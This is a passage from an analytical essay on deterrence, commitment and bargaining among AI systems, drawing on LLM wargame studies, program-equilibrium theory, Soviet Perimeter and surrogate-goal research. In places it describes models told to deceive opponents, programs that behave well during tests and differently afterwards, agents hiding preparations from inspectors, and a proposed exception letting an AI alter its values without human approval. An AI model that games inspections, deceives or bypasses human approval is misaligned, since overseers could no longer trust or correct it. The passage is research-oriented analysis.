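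*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found a more general effect of wording. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games simulating a dispute over American efforts to acquire Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that emphasized international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its normal level, at least in English. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 per cent of the games counted for this outcome, and only three of the models achieved it.

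The Greenland game is about pressure inside an alliance, so it reveals little about whether a nuclear threat would deter an attack. But it shows that a few sentences can move models towards restraint as well as away from it. Anyone who can write a model's instructions might therefore be able to make it seem like a dependable deterrent or an easy target.

### Training or objectives

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. Far more of the public writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve than about accepting a limited defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record could learn a distorted picture of how leaders behave.

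League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives influence whether AI players use nuclear weapons. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI players that set their own goals and described their moves freely. The crisis included nuclear demonstrations but did not become a war. When League and Dawson gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and held no demonstrations. League and Dawson then instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

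If the training text alone made models escalate, they should have escalated more in the first two versions than they did. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in two ways: they left goals open and did not offer a menu of options. League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered. Both explanations could also be true, since a model told to win may draw on the parts of its training text that describe winning through threats.

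Whether a model escalates out of habit or because of its instructions matters for deterrence. Developers could try to change habits through training, but if instructions cause the escalation, a cautious model may become dangerous as soon as a government or company orders it to prevail, and its rivals may have no way of seeing that order.

It is unclear whether newer models behave differently. Payne expected later versions to quickly replace the three models he tested, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of his games with them. The benchmark includes later versions of Claude and Gemini, but its results can't be compared directly with his because the task changed too. Answering the question would take many runs of the same game with old and new models, under the same instructions and without accidents that only escalate the conflict.

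## AI agents that can read each other's code

If a rival could read a model's instructions, it would not have to guess whether someone had ordered the model to win at any cost. States cannot give each other that kind of assurance, because a government's leaders may ignore its published plans for retaliation when the time comes. A program does what its code specifies, so an opponent that reads the code might learn what the program will do. In the first section's two-move game, the defender's threat was empty because the defender would rather yield than retaliate. The threat becomes believable if the defender first hands the decision to a program that always retaliates, and the attacker can read that program before moving.

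Visible code could also make promises believable. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium between programs that can read each other's code before acting.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In Tennenholtz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's code and then either cooperates or cheats. The programs meet only once, so neither can retaliate later. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, summarize his solution as a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise cheats. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, trace this program, usually called CliqueBot, to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

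The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the first section. Suppose A and B both submit CliqueBot. The codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

Suppose A switches to some other program while B keeps CliqueBot. B's program then cheats because the codes differ. A gets 0 if its new program cooperates, 1 if it cheats, and an average between the two if it chooses at random. All of these are less than the 3 A gets by keeping CliqueBot. The same is true for B, so neither gains by switching.

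In the repeated game, a player that cheated got 5 in the first round and faced retaliation only in later rounds. When agents can read each other's code, a player that changes its program to cheat faces retaliation in the same round, so it never gets the 5. Deterrence therefore works even between players that don't value future payoffs.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares the text of programs. A renamed variable or an extra space makes two programs different, so if two developers independently wrote the same rule, their programs would probably defect against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues studied a less strict approach, in which programs respond to a measure of how similar they are. Other researchers have tried to make cooperation depend on what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written.

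### Proving what the other program will do

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and cheats otherwise.

Two FairBots seem to face a deadlock, since each will cooperate only after proving that the other will. A result in logic from 1955, Löb's theorem, shows that they cooperate. Suppose that a proof system can establish that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. (Proof systems cannot establish that link for just any statement, so the theorem does not make everything provable.)

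If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate.

A real program cannot search forever. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of it cooperate if the length limit is high enough. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate in return. An opponent can get 3 by cooperating but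 never 5.

CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will cheat, does worse than DupocBot, which cheats unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. When the two meet, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot cheats. Duclaux and colleagues proved this by symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "cheat" throughout the code turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that cheats, so it must be the one that cheats. Two copies of CupodBot also cheat each other, because Löb's theorem now leads to cheating instead of cooperation: a proof that both will cheat would cause both to cheat.

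These programs could in principle search every proof up to the required length, but this would be too slow in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results mathematically instead of having the programs play the games.

### Simulating the other program

A program can also run its opponent's code to see what it would do. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating a program that never finishes as having cheated, which would give each player a payoff of 1.

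*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes Oesterheld's earlier solution to the problem of programs simulating each other endlessly. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, without examining its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, they may simulate each other in a chain of nested runs. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that choice, so both players always cooperate.

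A program that always cheats gets 5 in 5 per cent of games against this opponent and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. A program that cooperates gets 3. The chance of unconditional cooperation can't exceed 50 per cent, because always cheating would then average more than cooperating.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If the chance of stopping is 5 per cent, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number grows without limit. Raising the chance above 50 per cent would stop the growth, but a program that cooperated so often without simulating the others would not deter cheating in the two-player game. DiGiovanni and Clifton have since designed programs of this kind that finish running with more than two players.

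### Good and bad equilibria

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that the folk theorem also applies to programs that read each other, even if they meet only once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any outcome that gives each player an average payoff of at least 1 can therefore be an equilibrium.

Peace meets this condition, but so does mutual cheating. If B submits a program that always cheats, A can do no better than cheat, even after reading B's code.

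Exploitation can also be an equilibrium. Suppose B's program always cooperates with one particular program of A's, which cheats it half the time. A gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. Each program always cheats if the other player submits anything different, so a player that switches gets at most 1. B therefore does better by accepting the arrangement. Visible code can make an unfair bargain stable just as it can make peace stable, so each player has a reason to commit to a program that favors it before the other does.

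Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs to see which equilibrium they would reach. They used eight programs, including CupodBot, DupocBot and one that always cheats, and let the more successful ones become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual cheating was also an equilibrium. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did. This is encouraging, but the result depends on the choice of programs. None of the first eight programs chose its moves at random, so none could demand the unequal split described above.

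### Disclosing secrets on condition

Reading a program may not reveal everything its owner knows. One side may have private information about its strength and good reasons not to reveal it, and such private information can cause war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries disputing a territory. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover the army's weak point. Without an inspection, the first country knows only that the weak point is in one of two places, and it attacks neither because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. An inspection would show it where to attack, so the second country keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little territory, and the second country goes to war if its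 army is strong.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that discloses information only if the other side's program meets certain conditions. The second country's program reveals its strength and its weak point only if the first country's program will share its own information, offer an acceptable division and leave the weak point alone. The first country cannot learn the weak point and then exploit it, because a program that would exploit it would not receive that information. If a country submits a program that fails these conditions, the other country's program withholds its information and punishes that country.

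DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers any outcome that the players could reach by pooling their information. Such an outcome can be an equilibrium if each player, knowing only its own private information, expects to do at least as well as it would under punishment. Earlier results also required that no player could gain by lying about itself. The theorem drops that requirement because it assumes that players can withhold information but cannot falsify it. It also assumes that they share a trustworthy source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the theorem as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities.

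### Language models as readers

Before language models, programs were poor at analysing each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where every program received its opponent's code, the top three ignored the code and played at random. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters, so that an agent can respond to what its opponent's code appears to do without formally proving what it does.

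*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well 12 models read code. The models had to say whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

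This level of accuracy could be enough for deterrence. Suppose that B cooperates when it judges that A's program will cooperate, and that its judgement is right 88 per cent of the time. On average, A gets 0.88 × 3, or 2.64, by cooperating, and 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1, or 1.48, by cheating. With these payoffs, A does better by cooperating whenever B's accuracy is above about 71 per cent. But the programs in the test came from a public library, and their programmers had not written them to fool a reader. The test also covered only how a program treats a cooperative opponent, so it could not show whether models can tell which programs would retaliate.

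Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 play each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program that played ten rounds, after seeing its opponent's program from the previous stage. The researchers told some copies to maximize their payoff, others to do so cooperatively, without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative type, which the other two exploited only somewhat.

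The programs inspected their opponent's code mostly in the first stage. After that, those playing the Prisoner's Dilemma increasingly relied on simple rules such as tit for tat. The models still took account of the opponent's previous program when writing a new one, but much of the deterrence during play seems to have come from ordinary retaliation, which does not require visible code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate competition over many generations, and found that visible code did not consistently favour the cooperative agents. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two kinds of stable population, one cooperative and one deceptive. In a second game, in which players moved around a grid collecting coins, the agents that simply maximized their payoff took over.

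Glass had each player submit a strategy in plain English instead of code. One player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to share a sum of money with the other or take all of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 applied the strategies to make these decisions. Of the nine strategies, sharing only with those who would share in return did best, always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. Two other models made the same decision as Claude in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings.

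Cooperation required little sacrifice in this game, since a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. When two players would each share only if the other would, the text of their strategies was consistent with both sharing or both taking. Claude chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model and not to the strategies. Even so, a population in which everyone always takes remained a Nash equilibrium.

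Two of Glass's strategies punished players for how they treated others. Players using the first took from anyone who shared with exploiters, including players who shared with everybody. Players using the second took from anyone who would take from those generous players. The two groups could read each other's strategies, yet they punished each other for following them. When Glass simulated a population under strong competition, the first strategy survived and the generous players died out in about 80 per cent of starting mixtures. In the rest, the second strategy survived and protected the generous players. AI systems that openly threaten to punish aggression could come into conflict in the same way if they disagree about what counts as aggression.

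### Whether the visible code is the code that runs

All these games assume that each player runs the program it shows. Outside an experiment, an agent could show one program and run another, or replace its program after inspection.

Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always swap their programs for ones that look the same to the opponent but act differently. They prove that, if players do not choose programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without visible code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if both programs were going to cooperate, either player could substitute a lookalike that cheats. The opponent would still cooperate, so the cheat would get 5 instead of 3. Mutual cheating is therefore the only stable outcome.

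Testing a program does not fully solve the problem, because a program that can recognize a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. Smart contracts, programs that run on a shared network such as Ethereum, come closer because other contracts can read the code that the network will run. But a contract can only control what it holds, such as a deposit that it pays out if an agent breaks a promise. It cannot stop the agent from attacking a data centre.

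An agent can also mislead an inspector without hiding any of its code. It might have set something in motion elsewhere before the inspection, as Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. Today's most capable systems are also hard to inspect because their behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned numerical values rather than short, readable rules. An inspector can have all these values without understanding them. Leskelä compares the problem to neuroscience, where researchers have mapped the connections between a worm's 302 neurons but still cannot explain most of what the worm does. She suggests that later AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read if this brought them better bargains, in which case the earliest powerful systems would be the worst at making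 believable commitments.

Partial knowledge may still help. In a second set of simulations, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program an imperfect signal about which of the eight programs it faced. With one type of signal, programs that required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating always ended up cheating when the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, but every simulated population reached full cooperation when it removed 48 per cent. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when the signal identified the opponent exactly. The players had to choose from a fixed list, so none could write a program to imitate a cooperative one, as a real adversary would try to do.

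### Other ways to make commitments believable

Leskelä considers several ways AI systems might make their commitments believable, including reading each other's code, and finds a serious weakness in each.

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Agents inspect each other's code or internal workings | Complex systems may be unreadable, and an agent can hide preparations made elsewhere |
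| Central arbitrator | Agents jointly build a far more capable system to check their intentions | It may cost more than the agreements are worth |
| Networks of trust | An agent that two others trust vouches for each to the other | It depends on which agents happen to share a design or a history |
| Automatic devices | A simple mechanism carries out the commitment | It copes badly with complex agreements and unforeseen events |
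| Delegation | An agent with different goals bargains on its owner's behalf | Others must first be convinced of the delegate's goals |
| Repeated dealings | Agents lose future business or face punishment if they break their word | An agent may stay honest only until it can eliminate its rivals |

Enforceable contracts succeeded in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, which hints that an outside enforcer could be useful. The models proposed the contracts and voted on which to adopt, but enforcement was built into the experiment. Rival AI systems with no authority above them would have to build an enforcer that they all trusted.

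Several of these approaches work better for promises than for threats. Two agents that both want an agreement have a reason to show each other their code or pay for an arbitrator. The target of a threat has no such reason, and may do better by refusing to look at evidence that the threat is real. Leskelä sees simple automatic devices as the main exception. A machine that retaliates whenever a sensor detects an attack is too simple to carry out a complicated trade agreement, but a rival can easily understand it, and its owner can build it without the rival's help.

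## Threats that cannot be withdrawn

The Soviet Union came close to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack had killed the country's leaders. An owner that cannot back down may also be unable to correct a mistake. An aggressor can use the same kind of device for extortion.

### The Dead Hand

Soviet leaders came to fear a "decapitation" strike in the late 1970s, a writer with a book on the subject told Daily Kos (2009). NATO was preparing to put new missiles in Europe, and accurate missiles fired from submarines near the Soviet coast could later have left Moscow only minutes to react. Engineers began flight tests of Perimeter in 1979, and the system entered service in January 1985.

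IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes how Perimeter worked. The system lay mostly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked its communication links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and there were no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down, because someone was presumably alive to give orders. If the links were down, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

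In this account people made the final decision, but former Soviet officials disagreed about whether they did. General Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 1992 that the system could launch every missile automatically once someone had activated it. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a conflicting account from Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer. Surikov said that his team had designed an automatic trigger and his superiors had approved it, but that Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it was never built. Hines wrote up this interview from notes, and Surikov was recalling secret work from years before. A more recent report, The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker*, also describes people operating the system from the bunker.

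The Soviet Union kept Perimeter largely secret, even though a system can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, described another purpose. A leader who received an unconfirmed warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. This would have taken some pressure off leaders in a false alarm like the one Petrov handled in 1983. But the country also came to depend more on Perimeter's sensors and communication links. RAND, an American research organisation, lists a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main ways a nuclear conflict could start by accident.

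### Do people believe an automated threat?

A state that wanted to frighten a rival with automation would have to announce it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested how people in Britain might respond. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. Participants first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one version of the explicit threat, President Putin would give the order, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

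The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read the automated version put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the version with Putin in control. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. The automated version included a sentence stressing that a computer and not Putin would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second study with about 1,060 people. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

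In October 2024 they ran the experiment with 117 members of the British Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order.

| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Putin decides | Automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Russia | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental nuclear launch | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

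Automating the threat did not make the MPs significantly more likely to believe it, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Making the threat explicit changed the MPs' answers more than automating it did.

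The experiments also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the enemy that it is real. Every participant who read the automated version learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real state would struggle to prove this. It would not want to show its enemy the code, in case the enemy found a weakness, and it could gain from claiming to have a system it had never built.

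People in the first study also thought an accidental launch was 13 percentage points more likely with the automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear might encourage a target to back down. It can do so only if backing down removes the danger, for instance because the owner then switches the machine off. Otherwise the danger of an accident makes holding back less attractive, just as the fear of a first strike does.

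### Racing to commit first

In the game of Chicken from the first section, the driver who gives way loses 1, the other gains 1, and both lose 10 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, since the other can then only give way or crash. Both drivers can do this, so each has a reason to do it first. If both do it before seeing the other do it, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described this as the commitment races problem in 2019.

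Suppose that two AI systems can each either rush to lock in "drive on" or wait. If only one rushes, it wins. If both rush, there is a 5 per cent chance that both lock in before either can see the other's commitment. Otherwise the slower one sees the other's commitment and gives way, and each is equally likely to be the slower one. Each system's average payoff when both rush is therefore 0.05 × −10, or −0.5. If both wait, they play ordinary Chicken, where the average payoff to each is −0.1 in the equilibrium in which both choose at random.

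| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
| **A rushes** | 1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each system does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush, and they crash in 5 per cent of their meetings instead of 1 per cent. If the chance of locking in together were above 10 per cent, a system that expected its rival to rush would do better to wait. They would then be playing Chicken again, this time over which of them gets to rush.

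Greater intelligence may not solve this problem. Suppose each system takes a random time of up to an hour to commit, and the other needs 90 seconds to verify the commitment. The chance that the second system commits before it has verified the first's commitment is about 5 per cent. If both systems become ten times faster, they commit within six minutes and verify in nine seconds, and the chance is still about 5 per cent. Speed helps only if verification speeds up more than commitment does. With these payoffs, reducing the chance of a double commitment below 1 per cent would make the race less dangerous than ordinary Chicken.

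Thinking for longer is also risky, because the rival may commit in the meantime. A system that then discovers the commitment does best to give way. The rival can win this way only if the system is able to discover the commitment, so being good at predicting others can give rivals more reason to commit against it. To avoid this, a system may be tempted to commit before it has thought much about its rival, when it knows least about what the rival will accept.

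The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems each program a successor to demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before discovering that they are incompatible. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other had made a conflicting one. But a rival that knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each system has a reason to make its demand unconditional.

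A more careful commitment might avoid the crash. Clifton's research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation considers agents that commit to carrying out a threat only if the other side rejects a particular division of the prize, one that would give both sides more than they could expect from the ordinary contest. If both agents use the same rule to choose the division, neither has to carry out its threat. They may still clash if they use different rules or disagree about how much each side stands to lose.

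Some writers argue that an agent would not need commitment devices if it always followed the policy it would have chosen in advance, an approach called updateless decision theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats adopting this approach as itself a commitment. On that view, the order in which agents adopt it could still matter.

### Extortion and the refusal to pay

The device that made retaliation credible in the first section can also make extortion credible. A deterrent threat protects what the threatener already has, whereas extortion uses a threat of harm to take something from the victim. Suppose that system A demands computing time worth 10 from system B and threatens to attack B's servers if it refuses. B would lose 50 in the attack and A would lose 5. If A cannot bind itself, the threat is not credible, because after a refusal A would rather do nothing than lose 5. If A can hand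 the attack over to a machine that it cannot stop, B has to choose between losing 10 by complying and losing 50 by refusing.

Human institutions give extortionists little help in making threats they cannot withdraw. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a version of Leskelä's post, points out that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that bound him to kill his hostages. An AI system with a device that carried out its threat automatically would not need such a contract.

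B's best-known defence is a policy of never paying. If A thinks that B will refuse with probability q, then threatening B is worth

10 × (1 − q) − 5 × q = 10 − 15q

to A. This is negative once q is above two-thirds. A then has no reason to threaten, so B keeps its computing time and nobody attacks its servers. A reputation for paying has the opposite effect, since it tells every potential extortionist that a threat will be profitable.

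Always refusing hurts B if a threatener doesn't believe it will refuse. Suppose ten systems can threaten B. If B always pays, all ten make demands and it loses 100. If B always refuses and nine of them believe it, only the tenth attacks, and B loses 50. If three don't believe it, B loses 150, which is more than it would have lost by paying everyone. Even a threatener that believes B will refuse may still attack. It might have committed itself to attacking before it learned of B's policy, or it might attack B as a warning to other victims, in which case the attack is worth more to it than −5.

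The agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation shows that the threat game has two equilibria of this kind. In one, A threatens and B pays. In the other, A does not threaten because B would refuse. If A acts on the first and B on the second, A threatens, B refuses, and A carries out its threat. Refusing to pay is itself a commitment, so A and B can end up in the same race as the two drivers.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people usually reject very unequal splits. According to the same agenda, AI systems trained among other agents might acquire similar habits, and then carry out threats that are empty by Selten's test.

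Refusing every threat would also destroy mutual deterrence, since a system that never yields to threats cannot be deterred. B would need to refuse extortion while respecting deterrence, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In the Estonian scenario, Russia threatened NATO to keep land it had just taken. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that this could count as deterrence, because NATO had not yet acted, or as compellence, because NATO would have to abandon its promise to defend Estonia. Two AI systems that claimed the same data centre could likewise disagree about whether a threat was deterrence or extortion, and they would fight if both had bound themselves to refuse extortion and punish theft.

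### Giving a threat something harmless to hit

Another approach is to accept that some threats will be carried out and make them less destructive. An agent adopts a surrogate goal, an extra goal that it treats as important when someone threatens it but doesn't really care about, so threats against that goal do no real damage.

Suppose B pays 60 per cent of the time when A threatens its servers. A then expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 from making the threat, and B expects to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26. Now B acquires some worthless blank disks and appoints a representative that treats losing the disks as seriously as losing the servers. The representative pays 60 per cent of the time when A threatens the disks. B also makes the disks slightly easier to attack, so that A loses only 4 by destroying them.

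| Average result | A threatens the servers | A threatens the disks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.4 |
| B | −26 | −6 |

A prefers to threaten the disks. B still gives up computing time in 60 per cent of cases, so A has lost none of its bargaining power. B loses much less, because when it refuses, A destroys only some blank disks.

The representative must pay for the disks as readily as B paid for its servers. If it paid less than about 57 per cent of the time, A would earn more by threatening the servers again. B does not care about the disks, so it would be tempted to refuse once A had made the threat. It therefore needs a representative that will not be tempted to refuse, or some other way to commit itself to paying.

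Changes of this kind are called safe Pareto improvements, which the Center on Long-Term Risk credits to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). A Pareto improvement makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds whatever strategies the agents were originally using. The agents make conflict less harmful but continue to bargain as if it were as harmful as before, so they don't have to agree on what deal is fair.

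The disks almost meet this standard. If A would make a threat anyway, both sides do at least as well with the disks as with the servers, however often B pays. But the disks are cheaper to attack, which makes some new threats worthwhile. If B pays 30 per cent of the time, threatening the servers is worth −0.5 to A, so A would leave B alone if the servers were the only target. But threatening the disks is worth 0.2, so A makes the threat and B loses 3 on average. Such cases would be rarer if the disks were only very slightly cheaper to attack than the servers. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes surrogate goals as an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

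Agents that can make conditional commitments could also use a renegotiation program. Each agent keeps its original demands. If the demands clash and both agents have such programs, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. In the Center's example, two agents are arguing over the values of a successor they will build together. Their demands are incompatible, and under their original plans one of them would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, each still tries to seize control, but neither uses the device.

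### Why an agent might not agree to this

An arrangement that leaves every agent better off can still fail if each prefers a different version. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) identified conditions under which agents would all choose the same safe Pareto improvement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, no agent would end up worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. The result depends on assumptions about what the agents believe and what they can verify about how the others would have acted in other circumstances. The Center wants to know how far researchers can relax these assumptions, including when one agent commits before the other.

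Oesterheld has raised the more basic doubt that surrogate goals may be better than an agent's usual way of bargaining without being better than every alternative. In the example, B could instead bind itself to refuse all payment. If A believed this, B would lose nothing rather than 6. B has reason to choose the disks only if it thinks a refusal might fail to stop the threat.

Making conflict less destructive could also encourage larger demands. If A knows that a failed negotiation will destroy only some disks, it may ask for 20 instead of 10. The other side would then have reason to reject the arrangement. The Center is considering two tests to prevent this. The weaker test requires that an agent's demands not depend on whether the other side takes part in the arrangement. The stronger one requires that they not depend on whether the agent expects the other side to take part. The Center has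 not settled which test agents would insist on, or how developers could build systems that pass it.

The Center also thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If B decides how to bargain before adopting its surrogate goal, it can take a reckless position, knowing that only the disks will be at risk. If it adopts the goal first, the representative that decides how to bargain has something to lose. The need to adopt surrogate goals first could give agents another reason to commit early.

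The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda lists further practical problems. As with any delegate, A would have to be sure of the representative's goals. B might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. If each costs less to attack than the last, threats become profitable even when B seldom pays. In the example, B must pay at least 33 per cent of the time for A to profit when an attack costs 5, but only 9 per cent when it costs 1.

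The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that developers or the systems themselves might rule them out by accident. It plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule them out, and reports from informal experience that these models mostly reason poorly about the subject. A developer might, for example, sensibly forbid its AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, and thinks this would add little risk. But the system would have to decide for itself whether the exception applied, when nobody could check its decision.

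## Why rational AI systems might still fight

Surrogate goals would limit the damage when bargaining fails, but it is not obvious why bargaining between rational agents should fail. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by dividing the prize roughly as a war would have and sharing what the war would have destroyed. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the usual explanations of war do not address this puzzle. Scholars had pointed out that no authority stands above states, or that each side expected to gain more than it lost, but neither point explains why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

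### The bargaining range

Suppose that two AI systems, A and B, dispute a pool of computing power worth 1. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole pool, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. A fight is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to a fight, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a fight, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

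The range of splits that both sides would accept is as wide as their combined losses from fighting. Retaliation adds to those losses, so it widens the range. If each side lost 0.3 by fighting, both would accept any split that gave A between 0.3 and 0.9. Mutual threats can therefore stabilize very unequal arrangements as well as fair ones.

In this model, war does not have to follow when deterrence fails. If A holds only 0.4 of the pool, it would rather fight than keep that share, so B's ability to resist does not deter it. But B would rather give A another 0.1 than fight, and A would accept that.

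Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne that France and Prussia quarrelled over before going to war in 1870. The two sides could still add money to the deal, link it to another dispute or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. A lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, which is one reason to agree with Powell (2006) that wars over indivisible prizes are really failures of commitment.

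### Secrets and bluffs

Now suppose that A thinks it would win 80 per cent of the time, while B puts A's chance at 50 per cent. If fighting costs each side 0.1, A demands at least 0.7 and B will give up at most 0.6. No split satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.3 and the costs add up to only 0.2. If fighting cost each side 0.2, A would settle for 0.6 and B would give up as much as 0.7, so they could reach a deal despite the disagreement.

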